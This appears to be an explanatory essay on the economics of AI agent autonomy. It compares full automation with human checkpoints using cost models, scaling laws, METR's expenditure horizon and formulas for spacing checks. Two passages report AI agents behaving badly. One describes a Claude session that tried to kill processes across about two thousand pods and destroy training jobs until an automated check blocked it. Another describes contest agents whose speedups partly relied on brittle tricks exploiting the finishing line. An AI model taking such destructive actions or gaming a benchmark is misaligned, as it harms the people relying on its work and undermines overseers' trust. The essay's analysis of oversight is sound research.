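# Is full autonomy the economically optimal design for AI agents?

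## What "full autonomy" and "optimal" mean

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages, in pursuit of a goal. A chatbot that only drafts emails becomes an agent when it is connected to a mail server and can send them.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) that customers ran on the company's Claude models. Nearly half came from software engineering. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic can see little of what its customers' software does with Claude's output.

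Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that in most new sessions of the company's coding agent, an automated check has replaced the user's approval of individual actions. Whether this is the cheapest way to run an agent, including the cost of its mistakes, is a question about design rather than the model's capability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish autonomy from capability, defining autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. Developers must therefore still choose whether to remove the user, even when a stronger model makes that possible.

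### Three things that go by the name of autonomy

People use the word for at least three properties, and an agent can have some of them without the others:

- acting without approval of each step
- finishing a task without help
- having effects in the world that nobody reviewed

A coding agent might work all night and leave a finished change for a person to review before release. It completes the task without help or step-by-step approval, but its code doesn't affect customers until someone accepts it. Nuro, a self-driving company, has a roughly similar arrangement. According to Anthropic, Nuro's research agents run overnight and have finished work ready for review by morning.

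The morning review can only stop effects that have not happened yet. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check blocked the commands, which a person reviewing the work the next day would have been too late to stop. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes actions that write drafts, pending records or editable fields, which are easy to undo, from actions that commit, such as a final submission, a payment or an update to an official record. Whether an action is reversible depends on the action and not on who authorised it, so a developer can let an agent work freely on drafts and require a person's approval before it commits.

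For the purpose of comparing costs, full autonomy means that no person makes a decision between the instruction and its effects in the world. People may still set the goal and audit the results afterwards. Partial automation means that the agent does part of the work and people do, approve or correct the rest. The overnight coding agent is therefore partially automated, even if it runs alone for ten hours. An agent whose every action passes through an automated check, with no person involved, is fully autonomous regardless of how good the check is.

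### Where a person can step in

A checkpoint is a point where the agent's work pauses for a check. The checker is a person unless stated otherwise. The main kinds of checkpoint differ in when the work stops and what the person has to judge.

With **approval of each action**, the agent proposes a step and waits for a person to approve it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The person sees every step, but only in isolation, and a long task can have hundreds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls approval of each action impossible once agents carry out long and complex chains of actions.

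Under **plan approval**, the agent explores, writes down what it intends to do, and changes nothing until the user agrees. That one approval covers many actions, but only those in the plan.

In **final review**, the agent completes the work and a person accepts or rejects it before it takes effect. If the person reviews it only afterward, the review is an audit rather than a checkpoint.

**Escalation** means that the agent itself decides to stop and ask a person. Safin and Balta distinguish this from a "checkpoint", which is a pause at a fixed step regardless of what the agent produced. An auditor can see in advance where the checkpoints are, whereas escalation can bring in a person at a step nobody marked, provided the agent notices that it is in trouble.

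A person with the **power to interrupt** watches the agent and can halt or redirect it. This isn't strictly a checkpoint, because the agent keeps working unless someone acts.

Agents often stop to find out what the user wants, not just to guard against dangerous actions. When Anthropic sorted the reasons Claude Code stopped to consult its user, the largest group, 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, while 13% were to clarify a vague request and 11% were to ask for approval before acting. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also distinguishes stopping because an action is high-stakes or irreversible from stopping because the agent needs to know what the person wants. If the agent doesn't ask in the second case, it will likely spend hours doing competent work on the wrong thing.

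A developer also doesn't have to pick one kind for everything. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends mapping each type of action, such as a money transfer, a deletion or an outside message, to its own form of oversight. More generally, *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the level of autonomy as a setting in the software around the model that an operator can adjust per task and per tool. In Claude Code, a user can change it mid-session with a keystroke.

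### Scales of automation

The best-known scale for dividing work between people and machines comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a technical report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Its ten levels range from a person doing the whole job to the computer doing it alone. In the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.

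A single ladder gives one rating to a system that may be highly automated in some ways and barely automated in others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The overnight coding agent reads the code, diagnoses the fault and picks the repair on its own, but a person puts the repair into service. The paper also warns that automation changes what the remaining people do and can add coordination work, which is easy to leave out of a budget.

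In 2025, Feng and colleagues returned to a scale of levels, but defined each level by the user's role. They followed one request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, through all five levels, keeping the model and its tools the same.

| User's role | What the user does | What the agent does with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and drives the work | Suggests searches, summarises on request, completes lines of code |
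| Collaborator | Edits the plan, splits the tasks, can take over at any time | Reads and summarises sources while the user analyses data |
| Consultant | Gives direction and feedback, cannot take over directly | Plans and executes, asks which literature to pursue |
| Approver | Responds to blockers and signs off consequential actions | Asks for login details, confirms the format before writing |
| Observer | Watches the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | Produces the whole report, rerouting around obstacles |

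Only the observer's agent is fully autonomous by design. But Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI, so an agent whose approver is a second model would count as level four on their scale, even though no human makes a decision between the instruction and its effect. Safin and Balta also loosen the top level when they borrow it, letting the human observer intervene in the work as well as switch the agent off.

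"Partial automation" can also describe a workload in which some cases are fully automated. *Choose the Right Point On the Automation Spectrum*, an undated letter by computer scientist Andrew Ng, describes a hospital system that reads X-rays, issues a diagnosis when it has high confidence, and passes the remaining cases to a doctor. Ng calls this partial automation, which is accurate for the hospital as a whole, but no doctor decides the diagnoses that the system issues.

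### Optimal for whom, and in what units

The narrowest meaning of "optimal" is the lowest cost per accepted piece of work. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) formalizes this as the expected cost of obtaining one correct solution, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. The benchmark is a human expert's labour cost for the same problem. If an attempt costs $2 and half of all attempts succeed, a correct solution costs $4 on average. That figure assumes that telling good solutions from bad ones is free. If reviewing each attempt costs $5 and the reviewer makes no mistakes, the cost per accepted solution rises to $14, of which $10 is for review. That may still be a bargain compared with an expert who charges $40.

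A firm that wants the highest profit considers revenue as well as cost, so it may pay more per piece if it can deliver sooner or sell more. In Ng's example, an advertisement for a web page must be chosen within 100 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to take part, so the firm can only automate fully or give up the business. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) studies the cost side of the firm's decision. In its model, a firm chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for, and adopts no automation, partial automation or full automation, whichever costs least. Under partial automation, people do the remaining work, and the paper measures the extent of automation by the share of human work time that the AI replaces.

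A third standard is the greatest benefit to society, which includes externalities, or costs that fall on someone other than the party whose choice caused them. For example, patients bear much of the harm of a wrong diagnosis, and workers bear some of the harm of a lost job. Ng asks teams to consider workers' livelihoods when they choose a point on the spectrum. The design with the lowest unit cost, the most profitable design and the design that does the most good may not be the same.

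### When a check pays for itself

Whichever standard applies, the value of a single checkpoint depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that the work reaching the checkpoint contains a harmful error, q the share of those errors that the check finds, and L the loss from an error that gets through. Let c be the total cost of the check, including the reviewer's time, the delay and any good work wrongly rejected.

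Without the check, the expected loss per piece of work is p × L. With it, the firm pays c and still loses p × (1 − q) × L to the errors that slip past. The check is worth having when the loss it prevents exceeds its cost:

**p × q × L > c**

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose 2% of the agent's outputs contain a harmful error, each error costs $500 and each review of an output costs $5. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8 per output, so the firm gains $3 per review. A reviewer who catches 10% prevents only $1, so the firm loses $4 per review. The firm breaks even if the reviewer catches 50% of the errors.

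The other terms can change the answer just as easily. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1%, the good reviewer prevents only $4 of losses, less than the $5 the review costs. If the loss is $50,000 instead of $500, even the poor reviewer prevents $100 at the original error rate. The answer also depends on whose losses L includes. If the firm bears $200 of the $500 and people outside the firm bear the rest, the good reviewer is worth only $3.20 to the firm, so it will drop a check that prevents $8 of harm overall.

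The rule treats each piece of work as separate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows what changes when it isn't. Write h for the expected harm from one unreviewed action (p × L in the notation above). If errors stay where they are, the cheapest policy is all or nothing: review every action when h exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. Factory inspection has long had a similar rule. But if an error can spread through later actions that nobody reviewed either, harm grows faster than the number of unreviewed actions, and the best share to leave unreviewed can fall in between:

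a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

β measures how strongly errors spread. The formula applies when h is below c and the result is at most 1. In the book's examples, an agent should run with 78% of its actions unreviewed if its harm per action is a third of the review cost, and 8% if it is four-fifths.

That calculation sets q at 100% by counting every reviewed action as harmless. This assumption is generous to review, and the example of the two reviewers shows how much it can affect the result. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) models the automation level of the whole system and finds a similar pattern. The cost-minimising level falls when failures are more likely or more severe, when harm spreads more easily, and when oversight costs less.

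### The two arguments

Someone who favours full autonomy and someone who favours checkpoints can both accept the break-even rule. They disagree about the numbers that go into it. The argument for full autonomy runs:

1. Agents complete longer tasks with fewer errors as models improve, so p keeps falling.
2. People are slow and expensive next to software, and an agent at a checkpoint sits idle until someone answers, so c stays high while other costs drop.
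3. People approve too readily to catch much. In Anthropic's 2026 test they caught far fewer dangerous commands than an automated check did, so software can take over the checking as well.
4. Some work moves too fast for a person or is too complex to follow, and there, as Feng and colleagues grant, involving the user may introduce errors.
5. An agent that meets an obstacle can look for another route by itself, so it doesn't need a person in order to adapt.
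6. A vendor can spread development costs over many customers, and Li and colleagues find that this makes higher rates of automation worth paying for.
7. Therefore the cheapest, most reliable and most flexible design has no human decision in it.

The argument for partial automation runs:

1. Moving from good accuracy to near-perfect accuracy costs disproportionately more, as Li and colleagues argue, so it is often cheaper to let people handle what the AI gets wrong or cannot settle.
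2. Errors compound. A small mistake early in a long task can spoil everything that the agent builds on it.
3. People know things the agent does not, such as what a customer really meant, and so catch errors that the agent and an automated check would both miss.
4. Goals are often unclear at the start and conditions change along the way, and a short question costs less than redoing the work.
5. A few checkpoints, placed before the actions that are riskiest or hardest to undo, capture most of the benefit of review at a small part of its cost.
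6. Therefore an agent that stops at well-chosen points costs less in total than one that never stops.

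## The rising cost of removing the last errors

The premise that near-perfect accuracy costs more than it is worth rests mainly on a model by Li and colleagues, in which a firm chooses the level of AI accuracy that minimizes the total cost of wages and AI. Partial automation is optimal if that level is too low for the AI to do the work alone.

### What the firm pays

For a single task, the total cost with AI is

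**C = [δ(1 − r(a)) + (1 − δ)]wτY + κ(a, Y)**

where:

- Y is the number of decisions the task requires, such as X-rays to read
- τ is the time a worker needs per decision and w is the wage, so wτY is the cost of doing everything by hand
- δ is the share of that time that this kind of AI could in principle take over
- a is the accuracy of the system the firm chooses
- r(a) is the automation rate, the share of the automatable time that a system of accuracy a saves
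- κ(a, Y) is the cost of building the system and running it on Y decisions

Suppose the work costs $100,000 by hand, 80% of it is automatable, and a $20,000 system cuts the labor cost of that part by three-quarters. The firm still pays people $40,000, of which $20,000 is for the work the AI can't automate and $20,000 is for the remaining quarter of the automatable work. Including the system, the total is $60,000.

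"Full automation" here means r = 1, but a fully automated task can still involve a person, because the first $20,000 of human work remains. For example, light-truck drivers who inspect their vehicles may also listen to the engine, which a camera can't do. The AI only has to match the typical error rate of workers on the task, not be perfect.

### Why accuracy gets expensive

The AI cost κ has four parts: engineers' pay, training data, computing power to train the system and computing power to run it. Engineers' pay is the same at any level of accuracy. The other three costs rise as the firm demands a better system, at a rate that depends on scaling laws, which are regularities linking a model's performance to its size, its data and the length of its training.

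Li and colleagues estimated their own scaling law. They fine-tuned an image-recognition model (trained it further on a specific task) under 80 combinations of task difficulty, data and model size, then fitted a curve to the results. The curve predicts the model's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the truth. Data, training steps and model size each contribute a term to the loss, and each term shrinks as a power of its input as that input grows.

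For a two-way decision such as "defective or not", the fitted exponents imply that halving the training-steps term takes about 5.7 times as many steps, and halving the model-size term takes a model about 3.2 times as large. Training compute is proportional to steps times size, so halving both terms multiplies compute by about 18. Halving them again multiplies compute by about another 18 but removes only half as much loss. This makes κ convex, meaning that each equal improvement costs more than the one before.

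Labour savings follow the same pattern. Using a hundred times the training compute and four times the data raises the automation rate from 80% to 91% on a two-way decision, and from 35% to 75% on a 500-way classification. A hard task can therefore have a lot of worthwhile improvement left when an easy one has almost none.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, used a much steeper curve. It modelled the amount of training data as a power of the error rate, and its formula implies that halving the errors takes about 320 times as much data. The curves in both papers run in the same direction, but the slope is evidently hard to estimate.

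### How accuracy turns into saved labour

To put a value on accuracy, Li and colleagues need to know how much human time it saves. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an X-ray could show any of eight equally likely findings, identifying the right one takes three yes-or-no questions, so the entropy is three bits. An AI that narrows the eight to two equally likely candidates has removed two bits and left one for the radiologist. The automation rate is the share of the required reduction that the AI achieves:

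**r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)**

H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is the uncertainty left after the AI has done its part, and H_req is the uncertainty left when a worker finishes to the usual standard. In the X-ray example, if the finished diagnosis must leave no uncertainty, r is 2/3 and the radiologist spends two-thirds less time on this part of the job.

That last step assumes that human time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve. The main support is the Hick–Hyman law, a finding from 1950s psychology that reaction times in choice tasks rise linearly with entropy. Later studies found related patterns in reading and in decisions between two options. Applying these results to a radiologist's daily work is a large extrapolation.

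The assumption also makes partial automation look better than it is. It has the radiologist pick up exactly where the AI stopped, spending no time reading its output or deciding whether to trust it. In practice the AI will sometimes be confident and wrong. The loss measure penalises such errors heavily, so they lower r, but the radiologist can't tell which cases contain them. To find them, the radiologist has to recheck cases the AI has supposedly finished, and the model doesn't count that work.

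### Three outcomes

Under these assumptions, each bit of uncertainty the AI removes saves the same amount in wages but costs more to remove than the last. That leaves three possibilities.

If removing the last errors still costs less than it saves, the firm chooses **full automation**. If the cost of removing more errors exceeds the saving before the AI reaches the workers' standard, the firm stops there and people finish the job, which is **partial automation**. If the total saving doesn't cover the total cost at any level of accuracy, the firm chooses **no automation**. Svanberg and colleagues illustrate that case with a bakery that employs five bakers at $48,000 each. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of their time, so a camera system that did it perfectly would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain.

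A toy example with invented numbers shows how the balance works. A firm has $100,000 of labour, all of it automatable, and an AI system that automates a share r of it costs $5,000/(1 − r). The total is

100,000(1 − r) + 5,000/(1 − r)

which is lowest when (1 − r)² = 5,000/100,000. That gives r ≈ 78% and a total cost of about $44,700, less than half of what the firm pays without AI. Now let 100 firms with the same task share one system, so that each pays only $50/(1 − r). The cheapest rate rises to about 98%, at a cost of about $4,500 per firm.

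| Automation rate | Wages left | AI cost, one firm | Total, one firm | AI cost per firm, 100 sharing | Total per firm, 100 sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $100 | $50,100 |
| 78% | $22,000 | $22,700 | $44,700 | $230 | $22,200 |
| 90% | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $500 | $10,500 |
| 98% | $2,000 | $250,000 | $252,000 | $2,500 | $4,500 |
| 99.5% | $500 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,500 | $10,000 | $10,500 |

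A firm on its own that insisted on 98% would pay two and a half times what it would pay to do everything by hand. It could never reach 100% in the toy model, because the AI cost becomes infinite there. It could in Li and colleagues' model, where matching human accuracy has a finite cost.

In this example, people's share of the work falls with the square root of the AI cost, so a hundredfold cut in that cost reduces their share tenfold, whether the cut comes from sharing or from cheaper technology. But firms may not be able to share every cost. If a fifth of the $5,000 is customisation that each firm must pay for itself, the cheapest rate with 100 firms is about 90%, and people keep five times as much work as they would at 98%.

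### What the estimates show

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 tasks in 263 US occupations that involve judging something by eye, such as inspecting luggage or identifying animals. They asked 3,778 people who knew these occupations how often workers make mistakes and how often someone guessing blindfolded would be wrong. GPT-4o, a language model, estimated how many separate visual judgments each task contains and how many possible answers each judgment has, and five researchers checked its estimates.

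If every firm must build its own systems, automation is worthwhile for only 10.8% of the pay for this visual work. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms automate nothing, because most firms are small and a system costs about $3.5 million in engineering alone over its five-year life.

If all the firms in an industry group use one system for a given task, the share worth automating rises to 96.7%. If the whole economy uses one system, the share rises to 99.6%, and full automation accounts for 95.8 points of the 99.6%. Even where partial automation is still the cheapest choice at the industry-group level, the AI does 93.4% of the automatable work on average.

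This fits poorly with the paper's headline claim that partial automation is "often the long-run cost-minimizing outcome". Among firms that automate at all, partial automation is the usual outcome when each firm builds its own system. When firms share systems, people keep only a small part of the work. Li and colleagues describe economy-wide sharing as an upper bound, and they note that it only works for tasks that are similar across firms and that industry-specific AI services are generally not yet available. These limits could slow the change, but they aren't a reason to expect people to keep a large share of standardised work in the long run.

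Difficult classification limits automation even when an industry group shares its systems. Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on visual classification tasks, and in the model, automation covers nearly all of that work. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on tasks with 250 or more possible answers, where automation covers less than half of the work, and none of it fully.

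The 2024 forerunner considered only full automation, and compared the cost of a system as accurate as the workers with the cost of the workers. It estimated that 23% of exposed pay was worth automating for firms acting alone. Adding the option of partial automation should not make automation less attractive, so most of the drop to 11% probably comes from changed assumptions about costs and tasks. Either estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

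Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarizes the 2024 work by members of the same team, gives a figure of up to 88% if vendors serve whole industries and keep prices competitive. The article also warns that high development costs could leave a market with a single provider, and a monopolist would have little reason to pass the savings on to the firms that use its system.

### Does this apply to today's AI?

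The estimates come from small fine-tuned vision models. The largest had 88 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while current general-purpose models have many billions. Li and colleagues argue that the logic carries over because language models show the same diminishing returns. The general pattern probably does carry over, but the percentages are much less likely to.

Several of the inputs are questionable even for vision. The $3.5 million comes from an IBM project that forecast time series, not a vision project. The cost appendix also prices a chip that performs 4 trillion operations per second but lists its speed as 4 trillion per *hour*. If the model's calculations use the hourly figure, they overstate the price of training by a factor of 3,600, and therefore overstate the cost of high accuracy.

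A bigger problem is that general AI models keep improving without the individual firm paying for it. In the economic model, a firm has to buy data and training to get more accuracy, but a firm that uses a commercial AI model today can get it by waiting for the next release. Li and colleagues accept that firms start from a general model whose baseline is good enough for some tasks, but argue that for many others firms must still invest to reach the accuracy they need. Brookings calls this the "last mile" and treats technical progress as a fall in the price of any given level of performance.

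How much this matters depends on how fast that price falls. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE) quotes Neil Thompson, a co-author of both papers, as saying that vision tasks would take decades to become economical for firms even if costs fell by 20% a year. At that pace, the hundredfold drop that takes the toy firm from 78% to 98% would take about 21 years. But costs may fall much faster. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues which found that a fixed level of capability "becomes dramatically cheaper over time", and that frontier performance keeps getting more expensive. Convex costs are therefore a temporary obstacle for work that stays the same while AI improves, but they persist for work at the edge of what AI can do.

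Li and colleagues come close to conceding this in a footnote. They left very large models out of part of their analysis because such models "would trivially achieve full automation" at reasonable levels of task complexity. They had in mind models larger than one narrow task needs, but a vendor that sells the same model to millions of customers has already paid for the extra size.

In the model, accuracy beyond that of the workers also has no value, because the only benefit of accuracy is saved labour. This omits the cost of errors, which can be the main reason to want accuracy. If each error costs $50,000, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% saves $500 per piece of work, whether or not it saves labour. METR similarly argues that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%, and suggests counting "nines", so that 90%, 99% and 99.9% are equal steps.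 Each extra nine may be worth a great deal for an agent whose mistakes build up over a long task.

Both papers reply that systems better than people cost more to build than systems equal to them, so the equal ones become worthwhile first and can be used to predict correctly when automation will happen. This holds if firms buy accuracy one task at a time, but not if a general model arrives that already beats the workers at a low price, because the firm then never has to choose between equal and better. Svanberg and colleagues say that AI systems already outperform people in some uses, such as reading CAT scans. In those uses, the cost of accuracy is no reason to keep a person involved.

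### What agents cost on hard tasks

Firms that build agents on a general model still pay for accuracy, but they spend much of the money on running the agent rather than training it. They can let the agent work longer or try again, though these returns diminish too. METR's review cites results for AlphaCode, an early programming system from DeepMind, which solved over 15% of its problems with 1,000 tries each and over 30% with a million. Such gains also depend on having a way to recognise a correct answer. Where no automatic test exists, common methods for picking the best of many attempts stop improving after several hundred.

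The philosopher Toby Ord has asked whether rising running costs undermine the trend in AI agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. If running costs grow faster than time horizons, each new agent becomes less competitive with people even as it manages longer tasks. A LessWrong essay, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, finds that this hasn't happened. Frontier models complete tasks at their time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, according to the essay, and that proportion hasn't risen as models have improved.

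If the 3% is the price of one attempt and half of all attempts fail, each success costs about 6% of the human price, not counting the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. That is still very cheap, so the agent's running cost is a weak argument for keeping people on tasks of this kind, and the cost of checking the work matters more.

Open-ended work, by contrast, can always be improved further, and the easy gains come first. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) measures the budget at which an agent loses its advantage over a person in such work. At this budget, called the agent's expenditure horizon, both achieve the same improvement for the same money. If each spends more than that, the person achieves more.

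The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Over two years and 82 records, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. The resulting estimate was roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

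METR then ran six AI models as autonomous agents, starting from record 78, with up to $10,000 each for model use and computing time. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up on re-testing. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved the best result, a speedup of about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a 4% speedup.

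The horizon depends heavily on what human progress is assumed to cost:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

These figures also show how the agent progressed, since at each horizon its speedup must equal what a person would have achieved for the same money. Opus 4.8 had gained about 0.1% after $120 and about 1.3% after $3,300, and all further spending added only about 0.1 percentage points. METR explains such flattening by supposing that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so running the agent twice doesn't double the gain.

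Some of METR's choices favor people in the cost comparison. The $2,500 excludes the contributors' computing costs, which were modest, and background thinking, which one of them put at about 500 hours over a year. Experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' bills, and METR thinks its set-up ran them wastefully, though it doubts that a leaner one would change the horizons much. The starting point already included some improvements that AI had found, which left less for the agents to discover. But the contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's was worth accepting. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks that exploited the exact finishing line.

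The results are also out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*... notes that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and checks its own work more reliably than Opus 4.8. Both improvements would lengthen a model's horizon.

While the two curves cross, the cheapest plan is to spend on the agent until the next dollar would buy more from a person, and then switch. This is the same rule as in Li and colleagues' model, with a budget in place of an accuracy level. In both cases, people do the remaining work themselves rather than approving the agent's work. METR expects agents to eventually beat people at every budget, at which point the horizon will no longer exist. People would then have to justify their cost by improving the agent's work or catching its mistakes, because they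 could no longer do any part of the job more cheaply.

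## How often to check a long task

The argument for checkpoints also relies on errors compounding over long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the other steps, and that a single wrong step spoils the result. The chance that all n steps go right is

**(1 − ε)^n**

Small differences in reliability per step become large differences over a long task. If ε, the chance of a mistake at each step, is 1%, the agent completes 10 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, 50 steps 61% of the time and 200 steps only 13% of the time. Cutting ε to 0.1% raises the 200-step figure to 82%.

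### The half-life of an agent

Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that this simple model explains METR's early results on how success falls with task length. He measured length by the time a skilled person would need instead of counting steps. In his model, the agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work, so its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks, so its 50% time horizon is also its half-life.

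The model does reasonably well in controlled tests. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three curve shapes on 10,664 runs, and constant decay per step fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. The other eight had a threshold or cliff, where strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some critical length and then failed. On such tasks, an average error rate is a poor guide to where to put checks, because early checks find nothing and the agent needs help near the cliff.

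Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a reanalysis in which an agent that gets through the first part of a task is less likely to fail in the next. If that were true within a single task, checks would be most useful near the start.

But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of success against task length can't establish this. The same curve can come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant error rate per step. Suppose the rate is 0.1% for half the tasks and 2% for the other half. The average rate starts at about 1%. By step 100, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining attempts is about 0.3%, even though no agent became more reliable during a task.

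Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. In the first experiment, it got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had only 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 when the task had 48. A second model, from another family, showed a larger drop. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for the second model.

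When Zhao gave the first model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to the short-task level. So besides catching errors, a checkpoint may help by giving the agent a verified value to restart from. These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, and it isn't clear how much the result applies to a frontier agent writing software.

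### Agents that correct themselves

The constant-error model also assumes that mistakes are permanent, but real agents often notice that a command has failed and try something else. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes than an older one, which tended to repeat the failed action. If an agent repairs nine out of ten errors before they do damage, an error rate of 1% per step becomes an effective rate of 0.1%, and the chance of success over 200 steps rises from 13% to 82%.

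Developers can build more of the checking into the software around the model. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the state of the environment before each action. A language model reviews the run whenever the agent asks for help or a set number of steps has passed, and the next review comes sooner if the run seems to be going badly. If the reviewer decides that the agent has gone wrong, the software restores an earlier state but keeps notes on what failed. This improved average success by up to 6.57 percentage points. The gain is useful but modest, and it depends on software being able to restore the environment, which is possible with a test server but not after a customer has read an email.

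Such repairs lower ε but don't bring it to zero, so there is still the question of when somebody or something else should check the work.

### The cheapest spacing

Suppose the agent stops for a check every k steps, and each check catches every error. A check costs as much as c steps of the agent's work, so c is the review cost from the break-even rule, measured in steps. If a check finds an error, the agent redoes the whole k-step segment.

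One attempt at a segment costs k + c and succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k, so on average the segment needs 1/(1 − ε)^k attempts. There are n/k segments, which makes the expected total

**T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) / (1 − ε)^k**

When ε is small, the cost per useful step is roughly 1 + c/k + εk, leaving out a small term that doesn't depend on k. Here c/k is the cost of the check spread over its segment, and εk is the expected rework. Longer segments reduce the first and increase the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

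**k ≈ √(c/ε)**

For a task of 200 steps with c = 4, the totals are as follows, in units of one agent step:

| Error rate per step (ε) | Check every step | Every 20 steps | Every 50 steps | One final check | √(c/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,053 | 669 | 2,807 | 5.8 million | 9 |
| 1% | 1,010 | 293 | 357 | 1,523 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 245 | 227 | 249 | 63 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 240 | 217 | 208 | 200 |

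At an error rate of 1%, checking every 20 steps takes about a fifth as many steps in total as checking once at the end. At 0.01%, a single final check takes fewer, 208 steps compared with 240 for checking every 20. At 0.1% the choice makes little difference, since checking every 50 steps saves only about 9% over a final check. Checking every step is inefficient in three of the four rows, and even at 5% it takes more steps in total than checking every 20.

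The spacing doesn't need to be exact either. With ε at 1%, checking every 10 steps costs 310 and checking every 40 costs 329. A firm whose estimate of its error rate is off by a factor of four gets the spacing wrong by only a factor of two, so it still gets most of the benefit.

The table understates how much task length matters. One final check costs less than two evenly spaced checks when ε is below about 2c/n², which is 0.02% in this example. For a task ten times as long, the threshold is one hundredth as high.

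### The theorem and the older rule

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove the exact version of this result. The best spacing is

**k\* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − ε)**

For c = 4 and ε = 1%, the exact formula gives 18 steps, so the square-root approximation of 20 is close enough. The approximation gets worse when checks are expensive. For c = 100 and the same ε, it gives 100 steps, while the exact formula gives 62.

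The square root comes from an older problem. In 1974 J. W. Young asked how often a computer should save its state during a long calculation, in case it crashes. He found that the best interval is the square root of twice the time needed to save multiplied by the average time between crashes. The factor of two arises because a crash is noticed immediately, so on average it destroys only half an interval of work. An agent's silent error loses the whole segment, since nobody knows about it until the check.

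Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested their formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps on which the model got about 4.9% of steps wrong. They counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 model calls. Among the spacings they tried, 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively had the lowest total in model calls, as the formula had predicted. This is good evidence that the formula works when its assumptions hold. But the checker was a program that could calculate the right answer for any segment, and most firms have nothing like that for the work they want done.

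Error rates also varied sharply between points in the chain, but the paper proves that the expected cost still lies between the formula's results for the lowest and highest error rates.

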